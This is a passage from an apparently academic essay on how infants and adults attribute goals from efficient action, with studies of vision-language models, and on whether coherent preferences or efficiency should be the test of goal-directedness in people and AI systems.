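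A model solves the benchmark by matching its answer key, which Gandhi and colleagues based on earlier experiments with infants. The babies who watched these films reliably matched the key in only two of the six comparisons. The Bayesian model's near-perfect scores in the other four show that combining preferences and efficiency in one calculation is enough to give the answers the designers considered sensible, but they aren't evidence that the model reasons like an 11-month-old.

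### Vision-language models

The networks in these studies were small and specialised. Vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of text and images, are now the more relevant ones to test. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding in AI Models* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) gave eight of them a version of the object-swap test and compared their answers with those of 200 adults.

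In half of the films, a person or an animal goes to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum knocks something like a ball towards one of them. The objects then swap places, and the viewer chooses between two pictures of what happens next. The researchers scored a prediction as correct if the living thing went to the same object in its new place, or if the ball repeated its earlier path.

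The table shows how often each viewer predicted a move to the old object. The figures for the ball are 100% minus the published accuracy.

| Viewer | Person or animal | Ball or similar object |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% |
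| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% |

The first four models all distinguished living things from objects, and the last four did not. Comparing the two columns shows that Claude Opus 4.6, though usually wrong about people and animals, still predicted a move to the old object six times as often for them as for balls. Its main problem seems to have been a strong tendency to expect repeated paths. Qwen 3.5 Plus did at least as well as the adults on both kinds of film, so the failures of the 2023 networks are weak evidence of what later models can do.

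Treger and Ullman also trained two versions of a network on a similar task. One received a label marking each actor as animate or inanimate, and the other had to learn the distinction without that label. With 320 training examples, the first reached 100% accuracy and the second about 80%. Four times as much data raised the second only to 87%.

The researchers regard this as evidence that it helps to learn simple concepts first, as infants may do. But they designed the training data so that animate actors always followed objects and inanimate ones always repeated paths, so the label was enough to determine which the actor would do. A later experiment is more informative, because the network first learned to recognise animate actors by whether they moved on their own. It then reached nearly perfect accuracy, while a network that learned everything at once reached only 85% with the largest set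 of examples.

The test of the eight models leaves out the main part of inverse planning. No film contains an obstacle, so a model can succeed without assessing whether a path was efficient, by recognising a girl or a dog and predicting that living things return to what they chose before. A version of the detour test with plain shapes would avoid this problem. The training data may also have included descriptions of Woodward's well-known experiment, a problem that new combinations of walls and paths would reduce.

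## What infants represent when they attribute a goal

A man takes an umbrella on his way out, and his neighbour predicts that he will open it outside. She might reason that umbrellas keep the rain off, or that he wants to stay dry. She might also remember doing the same thing herself, or know that people who carry umbrellas into the rain usually open them. She would make the same prediction in each case, so we can't tell from the prediction how she reached it.

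Looking times leave us equally uncertain about babies, and psychologists have proposed versions of all four explanations. The explanations differ on whether babies think about minds, and on whether they judge efficiency or have just learned how people tend to move.

### Goals without minds

Gergely and Csibra think that babies need only relate an action to the state it leads to and to the physical situation. They divide an adult's explanation of an action into two stages. The adult first finds an end state that the action is a sensible way to reach in the circumstances, then attributes to the agent a desire for that end state and beliefs about the circumstances. On this view, babies begin with only the first stage.

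This requires much less of babies, because they can rely on their own view of the scene without considering anyone else's. Csibra and Gergely compare the later addition of beliefs and desires to the invention of complex numbers, which gave negative numbers square roots but left ordinary arithmetic unchanged. The simpler explanation still works except when someone pretends or makes a mistake. Children then need to consider beliefs, because the real situation no longer explains the action.

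The detour test cannot show whether babies go beyond the first stage, because the disc has no false beliefs. Csibra and Gergely accepted that they couldn't prove the babies attributed no desire to it. They suggested an indirect test with autistic children, who often have difficulty with tasks that involve attributing beliefs. If seeing the goal of a jump depends on attributing mental states, these children should find the detour test hard too. Csibra and Gergely expected them to pass, but nobody had tried it when they wrote in 1998. A pass would show that older children can have one ability without the other, but babies might still have both.

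The philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly have proposed another way to represent goals without representing minds. Michael and Christensen explain in *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading* (2016) that Butterfill and Apperly treat a goal as the function of a movement, much as pumping blood is the function of a heart. In the simplest version, getting a toy is the function of a reach if similar reaches have got toys before and this one happens partly because they did.

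Michael and Christensen object that Butterfill and Apperly's account doesn't explain how babies pick one outcome from the many that an action could have. When someone reaches for a tap, she probably means to turn it on if it is off, and to turn it off if it is running. To tell which, the observer has to know something about taps and notice whether water is flowing, but Butterfill and Apperly's system is supposed to be fast because it uses so little knowledge. The principle of rational action would help by excluding outcomes that the movement would bring about inefficiently. But reaching for a running tap is an equally efficient way to turn it off or turn it down.

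Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, raise a different objection, that functions leave out the person. Fitting a pacemaker helps a heart to pump, but it doesn't help the heart in the way you would help a friend. Toddlers of 14 to 18 months do seem to help people, for example by handing back something an adult has dropped and is trying to reach.

Roessler and Perner suggest that young children understand goals as reasons. For example, getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella prevents it, so a man going out in the rain has a reason to take one. A child can understand this without considering what he believes or wants, and the same facts give her a reason to pass him the umbrella. If this is right, young children should have trouble making sense of an action when they see nothing good about its goal, and Roessler and Perner cite evidence that they do.

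The idea that infants see goals as reasons fits helping better than it fits the detour test. It is hard to see what is good about one disc touching another, yet 12-month-olds treat the contact as a goal. Perhaps children see goals as reasons only later, when they start to join in other people's activities.

### Goals as states of mind

Luo and Baillargeon think babies attribute mental states, such as preferences, to agents from early on. If so, babies' expectations about an agent should depend on what the agent can see as well as what they can see themselves.

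The best evidence from the object-swap test that infants consider what the agent can see is that they formed no expectation when the agent could not see the second object. If they had considered only their own view, they should have treated the agent's approach as a choice between two objects.

Babies may not need to think about minds to produce this result. A screen blocks an agent's line of sight just as a wall blocks its path, and both are physical facts about the scene. Butterfill and Apperly build on this by proposing that babies track which objects an agent has "encountered". Encountering an object depends on conditions such as distance, lighting and barriers, and an agent cannot act on an object it has not encountered.

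False beliefs are a harder test. Suppose a girl leaves her chocolate in a drawer, and her brother moves it to a cupboard while she is out. Children under about four and a half usually fail when an experimenter asks them where someone in a story like this will look. But infants in their second year have seemed to expect a person to search where she last saw the object, in experiments that measure where or how long they look. Researchers have had mixed success in repeating these results.

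Zawidzki, a philosopher, argues that the infant results would not show an understanding of belief even if they are sound. He suggests that infants apply an enhanced teleological stance, in which the information available to an agent limits its means of reaching a goal, just as walls do. Going to the drawer is the sensible way for the girl to get her chocolate, given the information she has had. Butterfill and Apperly propose a similar rule, that an agent will go to the place where it last encountered the object.

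The problem with these replies is that the more an observer treats what an agent has seen as a constraint, the less this differs from attributing beliefs to the agent. One remaining difference is that beliefs depend on how a person thinks of something. For example, a girl who wants to speak to the postman won't go to her friend's father if she doesn't know that he is the postman. An infant who tracks only which things an agent has encountered, and where, should be unable to understand this.

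The disagreement matters less for the detour test, where the agent has no mistaken beliefs about the wall. The shortest route is therefore also the shortest as far as the agent can tell.

### Learning from one's own actions

Amanda Woodward and Jessica Sommerville have explored the idea that babies learn about other people's goals through their own actions. In the strong version, often called direct matching, seeing someone reach activates the baby's own motor plan for reaching, which brings to mind the plan's usual result. In a weaker version, babies get the general concept of a goal from pursuing goals themselves. Both versions imply that babies cannot see goals in other people's actions until they have some experience of pursuing goals.

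Some of the evidence comes from where infants look before a hand reaches an object. In *Looking Ahead*, Ambrosini, Reddy and colleagues (2013) showed infants an adult reaching for a large or small object. Infants of six, eight and ten months all looked at the object before the hand arrived when the adult reached with her whole hand. Only those of eight months and older did so when she used a precision grip, which is also harder for infants to perform.

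Age and skill increase together, however, so a better test is to give babies new experience. Babies start to reach for and grasp things at four or five months. In 2005, Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham put Velcro mittens on three-month-olds and let them play with toys that stuck to the mittens. After a few minutes, the babies looked longer in the object-swap test when an adult reached for the other toy. Untrained babies did not, and neither did babies in a later study who only watched someone else use the mittens.

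### What the mittens teach

Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, combined the mittens with a detour test. One group of 20 three-month-olds played with toys for three minutes while wearing Velcro mittens. Another 20 had the same toys but mittens without Velcro, and 20 had no training. All the infants then watched a person reach over a barrier for a ball. Then the researchers removed the barrier.

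The babies trained with Velcro mittens looked longer when the person still reached in an arch than when she reached straight for the ball (p = 0.015). The other two groups showed no reliable difference, and the trained babies differed from both (p = 0.008 and 0.011).

During training, no barriers stood between the babies and the toys, so the session gave them no opportunity to learn that people reach over things only when they have to. They also responded to an arched reach that they had not practised, which direct matching cannot easily explain.

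Skerry and colleagues trained another 52 babies with the Velcro mittens to test whether trained babies looked longer at the arched reach simply because it differed from their own reaches. Half saw the barrier in the person's way, and half saw it on the far side of the ball. Only the babies who had seen it in the way looked longer at the arched reach in the test. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.045).

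Skerry and colleagues conclude that the mittens helped the babies identify the person's goal, and that the babies already expected people to act efficiently. The babies could have learned this expectation from three months of watching people. They could even have learned it from their own earlier movements, though the researchers doubt this because babies that young can do so little.

### A ball that lights up

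If the mittens only help babies to identify a goal, a clearer goal should work without any training. In Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, 152 three-month-olds with no mitten training watched a person reach for a ball. In some films she picked it up, and in others she touched it and it lit up with a soft sound. Most of the babies first saw her reach over a barrier, and all of them then saw her reach with nothing in the way:

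| What the person did | Babies | Looking at the arched reach | Looking at the straight reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up the ball with a gloved hand | 20 | 18.0 s | 16.8 s |
| Picked up the ball with a bare hand | 20 | 9.7 s | 8.0 s |
| Touched the ball and it lit up | 20 | 15.4 s | 12.4 s |
| Same, but the barrier had been behind the ball | 20 | 8.8 s | 10.1 s |
| Stopped 2 cm short and the ball lit up half a second later | 20 | 15.3 s | 16.4 s |
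| Touched the ball and it lit up (repeat) | 26 | 12.2 s | 7.8 s |
| Stopped short and the ball lit up later (repeat) | 26 | 11.4 s | 12.9 s |

When the person lit up the ball by touching it, the babies looked reliably longer at the needless arch both times. They did not when the barrier had been out of the way or when her hand stopped short. The bare-handed pick-up produced a weaker effect (p = 0.043), which did not differ reliably from the result with the glove.

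The replication is the most convincing part. Liu and colleagues published their plan in advance, and nobody running the sessions knew which version a baby was watching. The difference between touching and stopping short was clear (p = 0.003), whereas the first comparison was barely significant (p = 0.049).

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that babies must learn about goals from their own reaching. They also suggest a different explanation of the mittens' effect. Picking up an object is hard to follow by eye because it depends on the grip and the object's weight. A toy that sticks to a mitten moves as soon as the mitten touches it, so the baby can easily learn what contact can do.

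The motor explanation can't account for why only some of the babies looked longer at the arch, if it relies on resemblance to their own actions. Three-month-olds can already bat at things, and batting is more like touching a ball than like picking one up. But the babies whose barrier stood behind the ball saw the same hand make the same movements, and they did not look longer at the arch.

Liu and colleagues are less sure that the babies were judging efficiency. The barrier disappears before the test, so when the hand repeats its arched reach, the babies see a familiar event with an object missing from the hand's path. They may have noticed the missing object without expecting the person to take the shortest route. The earlier experiment in which six-month-olds expected a low jump over a low barrier avoids this problem, because a barrier still stood in the agent's way. Nobody had run an equivalent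 experiment with three-month-olds when Liu and colleagues wrote.

### Is the goal an object or a place?

Three-month-olds may fail the object-swap test because the reaches they see are ambiguous, not because they are inexperienced. If a person always reaches to the bear on the left, the goal could be the bear or its location. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) suggests that only older babies assume the goal is the object.

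In their version of the usual test, the objects lit up when the person touched one of them. Twenty three-month-olds still looked for the same time (22.0 seconds) whether the hand then went to the new object or the new place. The researchers next gave babies evidence that favoured one explanation, using groups of 24:

- When the person had reached for the same object in two places, babies looked longer if he switched objects (13.2 seconds against 9.5).
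- When he had reached to the same place for two objects, they looked longer if he switched places (13.2 seconds against 7.3).

The second result could mean that babies expected the same movement rather than the same destination. So in a further experiment, the man sat somewhere else during the test, so both reaches followed new paths. Babies again looked longer when he reached to a new place (15.0 seconds versus 9.3).

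Varied routes seem to help here much as they did with Csibra's box, by showing what stays the same when the movement changes. But babies might only have linked the hand with whatever it kept touching. Woo and colleagues tested this with films in which the person's hand fell passively onto an object, and babies showed no sign of inferring a goal. If babies were only linking hand and object, they should have done so with these films too. Because this is a null result, it weakens the simpler explanation but doesn't rule it out.

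The first experiment took place in a laboratory, and the others took place over video calls with a different actor. These changes make the difference between ambiguous and clear evidence less certain, and for object goals that difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). The findings for places and objects don't depend on that comparison.

### Pooling the youngest babies

Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, reanalysed the individual looking times of 650 babies aged two to four months, from eight published and unpublished papers. They estimated how much various features of the experiments increased looking at the unexpected event. The table gives estimates from their supplementary analysis, with 90% intervals in brackets:

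| Feature of the experiment | Detour test | Object-swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Baby had trained with Velcro mittens | 1.8 s (0.3 to 3.3) | 1.0 s (−1.0 to 3.1) |
| Action had its effect on contact | 2.2 s (0.9 to 3.5) | – |
| Action visibly changed the object | 0.7 s (−1.0 to 2.5) | 2.3 s (−1.2 to 6.6) |
| Barrier was in the way at first | 1.8 s (0.7 to 3.0) | – |
| Evidence pointed to one goal | – | 3.4 s (0.6 to 6.5) |
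| Agent could see both objects | – | 1.8 s (−0.7 to 4.4) |

The gaps between conditions in the original experiments were roughly twice as large, so each figure is probably about half the feature's full effect.

Liu and Almeida conclude that the strongest influences are whether an action has a visible effect on contact and whether the evidence makes the goal clear. Their data show that other things besides mittens help, but not that mittens matter less, since the estimate for training in the detour test is close to the estimate for contact and their intervals overlap almost completely.

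The evidence behind these numbers is also narrow, despite the total of 650 babies. All the detour data come from the two papers by Skerry and Liu and their colleagues, and only 46 babies saw an action without contact. The eight papers do not include the original mitten study by Sommerville, Woodward and Needham, and its absence may have lowered the estimate for training in the object-swap test. When Liu and Almeida allowed the effects to vary between experiments and papers, every interval included zero. The data favoured the simpler models in the table, but two papers are too few to tell how much results differ between papers.

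The last row concerns Luo and Baillargeon's claim that babies need to see an agent choose. The estimate is in the direction they would predict, but its interval includes zero. One of the papers behind the estimate, by Luo, tested 36 babies. Liu and Almeida excluded 14 of these babies from their main analysis for having too much influence on the result, out of 31 exclusions.

Experience still seems to matter for older infants. Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, tested 80 nine-month-olds and found that practice with a tool improved their understanding of someone else's action, especially among infants who started with poorer skills. This is good evidence that practice helps, but it doesn't settle whether infants learn what a goal is or how the tool works.

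Recordings of brain activity are similarly hard to interpret. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff review them alongside evidence from babies' eyes and movements in *Advances in understanding the perception-production link*. Motor areas become active when babies watch other people act, as direct matching predicts. But *Motor Activation During the Prediction of Nonexecutable Actions in Infants* reports the same kind of activity in nine-month-olds watching an action they could not perform. These babies had no motor plan to match the action with, so the activity may come from predicting it by other means.

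### Learned paths

Markus Paulus, a developmental psychologist, favours a simpler explanation, in which babies learn which events usually follow others. A baby who has watched a hand go left several times expects it to go left again, without needing an idea of a goal or judging whether the movement was efficient.

The main support comes from anticipatory gaze, which is where a baby looks before an action is complete. Cannon and Woodward reported in 2012 that 11-month-olds looked ahead to the object a hand had reached for before, even after the objects had changed places. Ganglmayer, Paulus and colleagues tried to repeat this in more than one laboratory in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019), but their infants looked ahead along the hand's earlier path, whichever object was there.

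This seems to be evidence against goal attribution, because the infants had a chance to show that they expected the hand to follow the object, but they expected it to repeat its movement. It also agrees with Sirois and colleagues' findings about familiar paths.

The usual reply is that anticipatory gaze and looking time measure different abilities. *Reduced Mu Power in Response to Unusual Actions Is Context-Dependent in 1-Year-Olds* distinguishes predicting an action from evaluating it, and cites signs of both from six months of age. In his lecture slides, *Origins of Mind*, Butterfill cites an experiment by Daum and colleagues (2012) that used both measures. Nine-month-olds' looking times suggested that they had noticed a change of goal, but their anticipatory gaze did not.

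The reply is plausible because a baby who looks ahead has to predict where the hand is going while it is still moving, and the easiest guess is that it will take its old path. Once the hand has arrived, she has several seconds to notice that it is touching the wrong toy. An adult who knows that her keys are in a new place may still glance first at the hook where they used to hang.

But this reply weakens what researchers can claim. The principle of rational action is supposed to let an observer predict what an agent will do next. If babies recognise an odd action only after seeing it, longer looking shows that they can evaluate actions but doesn't show that they can predict them. The reply would also be too convenient if researchers used it to dismiss gaze results they disliked while keeping the ones they liked. The study in which 14- to 16-month-olds looked more at the closer of two balls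 also relied on gaze.

Learned paths explain the detour test much less well, where babies look longer at the repeated jump. Paulus could answer that babies have learned, from months of watching people and pets, to expect them to go straight to things when nothing is in the way, but that expectation cannot explain Liu and Spelke's results with the low barrier.

Familiarity also does not explain the three-month-olds' responses. They must have seen people pick things up thousands of times, and can hardly ever have seen a ball light up at a touch. If they learned from frequency, they should have had a clearer expectation about the pick-ups. Instead, their expectation was clearer for the glowing ball, perhaps because they could more easily see what the touch had achieved.

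Ganglmayer and colleagues' result is a stronger objection to selectivity as a criterion than to efficiency. It makes the object-swap test weaker evidence that infants expect an agent to keep going to the same object, but the films had no barrier that could make a path more or less efficient.

### Which explanations need efficiency?

Efficiency is essential to Gergely and Csibra's explanation, because without it the baby has no way to connect the movement with an end state. It matters almost as much to Roessler and Perner, since an umbrella gives the man a reason only if it is a good way to stay dry. If goals were treated as functions, past success would matter instead of efficiency, so a clumsy method would still have a goal if it had worked often enough.

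Babies who attribute mental states also need to assume that agents act efficiently, but they can judge efficiency by what the agent knows. For example, walking round a hedge is still sensible if the agent has never seen the open gate behind it.

In direct matching, a baby recognises an action by its likeness to one of her own, so she doesn't need to consider its efficiency. Butterfill's Origins of Mind offers a way to keep both ideas. It treats the principle of rational action as a description of what babies work out, namely which outcome the movement is the best available way to reach. They could work this out through motor processes, by running action planning in reverse. Csibra and Gergely themselves called simulation a natural way to find the most efficient action.

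Butterfill goes further and suggests that nine-month-olds do this only for actions similar to their own. He explains their responses to moving discs as a quick perceptual impression of life, like the one that makes randomly moving arrows appear to hunt. If he is right, the arrows and the discs should fool babies in the same ways. His account also has to explain why babies stop responding to the jump when the barrier is out of the way, even though the disc looks just as lively.

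Another possible explanation is that babies learn which paths agents usually take and don't consider efficiency at all. Those paths are often short, so a baby who had only learned what usually happens would have many of the same expectations as one who considered efficiency. Their expectations would differ when an agent has always taken a roundabout route and a shorter one opens, or when it meets an obstacle of a kind the baby has never seen. In looking-time studies so far, babies of six months and older have mostly responded as though the shorter route mattered.

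## Efficiency or coherence as the test of having a goal

Anyone watching a woman run for a bus, buy a coffee and hunt for her glasses would say that she had goals, without first checking that her preferences were consistent. Yet some philosophers count inconsistent preferences against the claim that an AI system has goals. Unless the two cases differ in some relevant way, the same standard should apply to both.

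### What coherence requires

Decision theorists write A ≽ B when an agent ranks A at least as high as B. Two axioms make a set of preferences into a ranking:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both if the agent is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Two more axioms deal with gambles. Continuity means that if an agent ranks A above B and B above C, it finds some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Independence means that an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfying all four axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability.

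To see what can go wrong without transitivity, take a man who prefers a mug to a cap, a cap to a scarf, and a scarf to a mug. He will pay £1 to swap what he has for something he prefers. He starts with the mug:

| Trade | What he has now | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Mug for scarf | Scarf | £1 |
| Scarf for cap | Cap | £2 |
| Cap for mug | Mug | £3 |

He is back where he started and £3 poorer, and a trader could repeat this until the man ran out of money. Philosophers call this a money pump. It only works if the man doesn't look ahead, since he might refuse the first trade if he saw how the series would end.

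An incomplete ranking does less harm than a circular one. A woman who can't rank two very different jobs violates completeness, but she won't end up worse off as long as she never accepts something worse than an option she has already turned down.

### The case for coherence

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that an agent's attitudes have to fit together. Suppose a man pours a cup of coffee down the sink. He may want a clean cup, or he may believe the coffee is poisoned and want to protect his guests. Almost any desire will explain the action if we add a suitable belief. To choose between the explanations, we need beliefs and desires that are largely consistent with one another and make sense of much else he says and does.

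In his 1970 paper "Mental Events", Davidson compared attributing preferences to measuring length. If one stick seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would suspect our measurements. Similarly, if all of a man's choices formed cycles like this, we would have no grounds for saying what he preferred.

Davidson thought people could be irrational, but only against a background of attitudes that mostly made sense. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* applies a similar standard to language models. Its conditions for counting an internal representation as a belief include logical consistency "(or just about)" with the model's other representations and use across different domains.

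Decision theory adds the argument that coherent preferences make an agent's choices easier to predict. Ten options make 45 pairs. If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and stable, nine choices between neighbours in its ranking are enough to predict all 45. Without transitivity, an observer may have to see every choice, and without stability, even seeing them all won't be enough to predict later ones.

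This matters most when goals conflict. If you watch a robot take the shortest path to the kitchen, you may be able to tell that it is fetching coffee, but not whether it would stop for a child in its way. To predict that, you need to know how it ranks the two outcomes.

But Davidson's standard seems too strict as a test of having any goal at all. He believed that creatures without language had no beliefs or desires in the full sense. Most of us would still say that a cat crouching by a mousehole is trying to catch a mouse.

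### Coherence without a goal

In another way, coherence is too lenient a test. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that an agent's preferences can be coherent without its behaviour being goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

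When a garden gate swings in the wind, we can invent a utility function that gives 1 to the exact sequence of swings it makes and 0 to every other sequence. The gate then maximises this function, though it isn't trying to do anything.

We can describe the man with the mug as coherent in the same way. If his options are "a scarf after having a mug" and "a mug after having a cap", he never faces the same option twice, so his choices aren't circular. We can call him incoherent only once we have decided that a mug is the same option whenever he is offered it.

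*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace's longer reply, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), defends a connection weaker than strict implication, a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a force could arise when the man notices that he has paid £3 for his own mug, because if he cares about his money, he has a reason to get rid of the circle in his preferences.

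That gives an agent with some goals a reason to make them consistent, but it gives the gate no reason to do anything. The axioms help to identify goals only if we first limit what the preferences can be about, for example to where things end up. That limit, which is not one of the axioms, is what excludes the gate.

### The case for efficiency

According to *Origins of Mind*, an observer explains a single action by looking for an outcome that the action is a best available way of bringing about. The observer has to compare possible actions, such as taking a long path or a short one, but doesn't need to rank the outcome against other things the agent might want.

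Even the money pump argument depends on this kind of reasoning. Paying £1 for the scarf makes sense only because the man wants it. Showing that he is incoherent because his preferences form a circle requires crediting him with three goals, one for each trade, and each trade is a sensible way to get what he wants next.

People sometimes make circular choices too, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a 1969 experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered students pairs of gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Some students tended to choose the larger prize when the odds were close, but the better odds when they were far apart. Tversky had selected the students because they showed signs of this pattern in an earlier session, and later researchers have disputed how much of it was chance. But nobody concludes from such choices that the students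 weren't trying to win money.

Some researchers also doubt that coherent preferences are the right standard for people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumption that human rationality means maximising the satisfaction of preferences.

Experiments with adults support part of the case for efficiency. In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) scanned 49 adults while they watched films based on infant studies. In some films, an agent took a needlessly long route or switched to a different goal, events that other adults had rated as surprising. Brain regions involved in directing attention responded more to surprising events than to expected ones, but early visual areas did not, so the adults were probably not reacting only to how the films looked.

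The adults' surprise at a changed goal shows that they expect some consistency, but it doesn't show that they stop seeing a goal when behavior is inconsistent. If a friend who always orders fish one day orders steak, you may be surprised, but you still think she wanted the steak.

Liu and colleagues did not show adults an agent that chose in a circle and ask whether it was trying to get anything. The claim that adults would still see a goal rests on everyday examples like the steak, and on the finding that infants can attribute a goal without knowing the agent's preference. An experiment could show adults an agent that makes efficient detours but chooses in a circle, then ask them what each detour was for and what the agent will choose next. If efficiency is the everyday test, adults should find the detours easy to explain even if they can't predict the next choice.

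### Any movement is efficient for something

Efficiency has a problem much like the one the gate poses for coherence. Any movement is a perfectly efficient way of making that movement, so the evidence always fits more than one goal, which philosophers call underdetermination. Csibra responded by ruling out the movement itself as a goal, but people sometimes move for the sake of moving, as when they dance. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, tested whether adults consider movement itself a possible goal.

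In their first experiment, 128 adults watched a cartoon character called Tim jump, slide to one side and back, jump again and slide to the other side. For 26 of them, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, and Tim's movements put each ball in the box of the same colour. All 26 said he meant to sort the balls. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. About half of them (50) said Tim simply meant to make the movements, for example "to jump, and then slide". Another 33 suggested a purpose not shown in the scene, such as reaching for something in the air, and only two said he had no intention.

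People's answers about Tim's goal matched what they expected him to do next. Of those who thought the movement was the goal, 84% expected him to continue the pattern. Of those who saw the same film but thought he had an outside purpose, 58% did, which was no better than chance.

In a second experiment, Schachner and Carey also asked what Tim was keeping secret, to check whether people had described the movements only because they had nothing else to say. Nobody named the movements as the secret, and 42 of the 60 people said that they didn't know or that there was no secret. In another version, Tim was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path. None of the 30 people who saw this thought the movements were his goal, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself.

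The third experiment varied efficiency. Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. In the other versions he then jumped away again, and sometimes kept going back and forth:

| Tim's jumps | Said the movement was the goal |
|---|---|
| Towards the box | 0 of 30 |
| Towards, away | 10 of 30 |
| Towards, away, towards | 12 of 30 |
| Towards, away, towards, away | 13 of 30 |
| Towards, away, towards, away, towards | 10 of 30 |

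The effect appeared even when Tim retreated from the box only once, and more repetition did not reliably increase it. It also didn't matter whether he ended up where he had started. Schachner and Carey conclude that people see the movement as the goal when an action looks intentional but isn't an efficient way of doing anything else.

Probability theory explains why attributing a movement goal should be a last resort. Suppose Tim's goal could be any of 1,000 patterns of movement, all equally likely, and there are two equally efficient ways to sort the balls. If the movement itself is his goal, the chance of seeing one particular sorting pattern is 1 in 1,000. If he is sorting, it is 1 in 2. Seeing that pattern therefore favours sorting by 500 to 1. Without the balls, he can't be sorting, so a movement goal becomes much more plausible.

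So Csibra's rule is probably too strict for adults, who treat movement itself as an unlikely but possible goal. Children may do the same. Schachner and Carey cite a study in which infants watched someone make a toy mouse hop across a table. The infants copied the hopping much more often when the mouse ended up at an empty spot than when it hopped into a house. But the control babies in the detour test apparently did not take the disc's pointless jumping as its goal. If they had, they would have expected more jumping. A faceless disc may not have looked intentional enough to them.

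Efficiency doesn't determine which goal people attribute, either. In the four versions where Tim jumped away from the box, 57 of 120 people still gave him an outside goal. Some thought he was hesitating to put the star in the box, or even teasing it. The researchers also gave Tim eyes and a human name and asked about his intention, so their experiments are better evidence of which goal people choose than of what makes them see a goal at all.

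Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the same behavior can fit several goals. When a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or not being hungry. Each new test, such as replacing the cheese with cream cheese, rules out some descriptions of the goal but leaves others. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system.

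Their examples support only the weaker conclusion that we may never find the one correct description of the mouse's goal. On every description they offer, the mouse is after something. Difficulty in saying exactly what the goal is doesn't make its existence a matter of opinion, just as a mountain's existence isn't a matter of opinion even though it is hard to say exactly where the mountain ends.

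A better example is a maze with no cheese in it. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as a cheese-seeking mouse could. Efficiency is evidence of a goal only if some actions would serve that goal better than others.

### Is it a double standard?

Several philosophers have suggested that we judge AI systems more harshly than people. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) observes that if humans produced the kind of text language models do, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative answers, and he asks whether we should say the same of the models.

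Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, answer yes, and they accuse sceptics of holding models to a standard that people don't meet. Sceptics point out that language models make things up, plan badly and fail when someone rewords a familiar puzzle. Under the heading "All of This, and More is True of Humans!", Cappelen and Dever reply that adults hold contradictory beliefs and fall for well-known biases, and that eight-year-olds often invent things or ignore the question, yet we don't conclude that these people have no minds.

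Applied to incoherent preferences, the argument goes like this:

1. People's preferences are often incoherent.
2. People nevertheless have goals.
3. So this much incoherence is compatible with having goals.
4. Some AI systems are no more incoherent than people.
5. So we can't deny that those systems have goals merely because they are incoherent.

The conclusion is modest. It removes one reason for denying that a system has goals, without showing that the system has any.

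How far a given model satisfies the fourth premise is an empirical question, but Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that all of them will be somewhat incoherent. On his account, any system that works by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences when prompted to choose between actions, and he presents this as a limit on its agency. People aren't ideally rational either, so his result would count against models having goals only if their incoherence were worse than ours.

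Cappelen and Dever consider three ways in which models might do worse than children. Models might make more mistakes than even an eight-year-old, make more extreme mistakes, or fail at things that no child would get wrong. Cappelen and Dever reply that the number of mistakes depends on the tasks. A model will beat a child at some kinds of planning and lose at others, so sceptics need to say which kinds matter. As for extreme mistakes, they point out that people also give absurd answers when they are drugged, distracted or suffering from dementia.

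They also reject the objection about strange mistakes, but it seems to me the most serious of the three objections about goals. Much human inconsistency has a familiar explanation. A man who plans to save money and then buys a coat has given in to temptation, which we can often predict. If a model reversed its choice because someone had swapped the labels on two options, we would have less reason to think it wanted either of them. Still, wording and order also sway people, so the difference would have to be one of degree.

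Another reply to the charge of a double standard is that we have much more evidence about people. We know what it is like to want something, and other people have bodies and brains like ours. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that a stranger has goals and 50% sure that a certain AI system does. You then learn that both are incoherent in a way that is five times as likely in something without goals as in something with them. You should now be about 99.5% sure about the stranger but only 17% sure about the system, even though you treated the evidence the same way both times.

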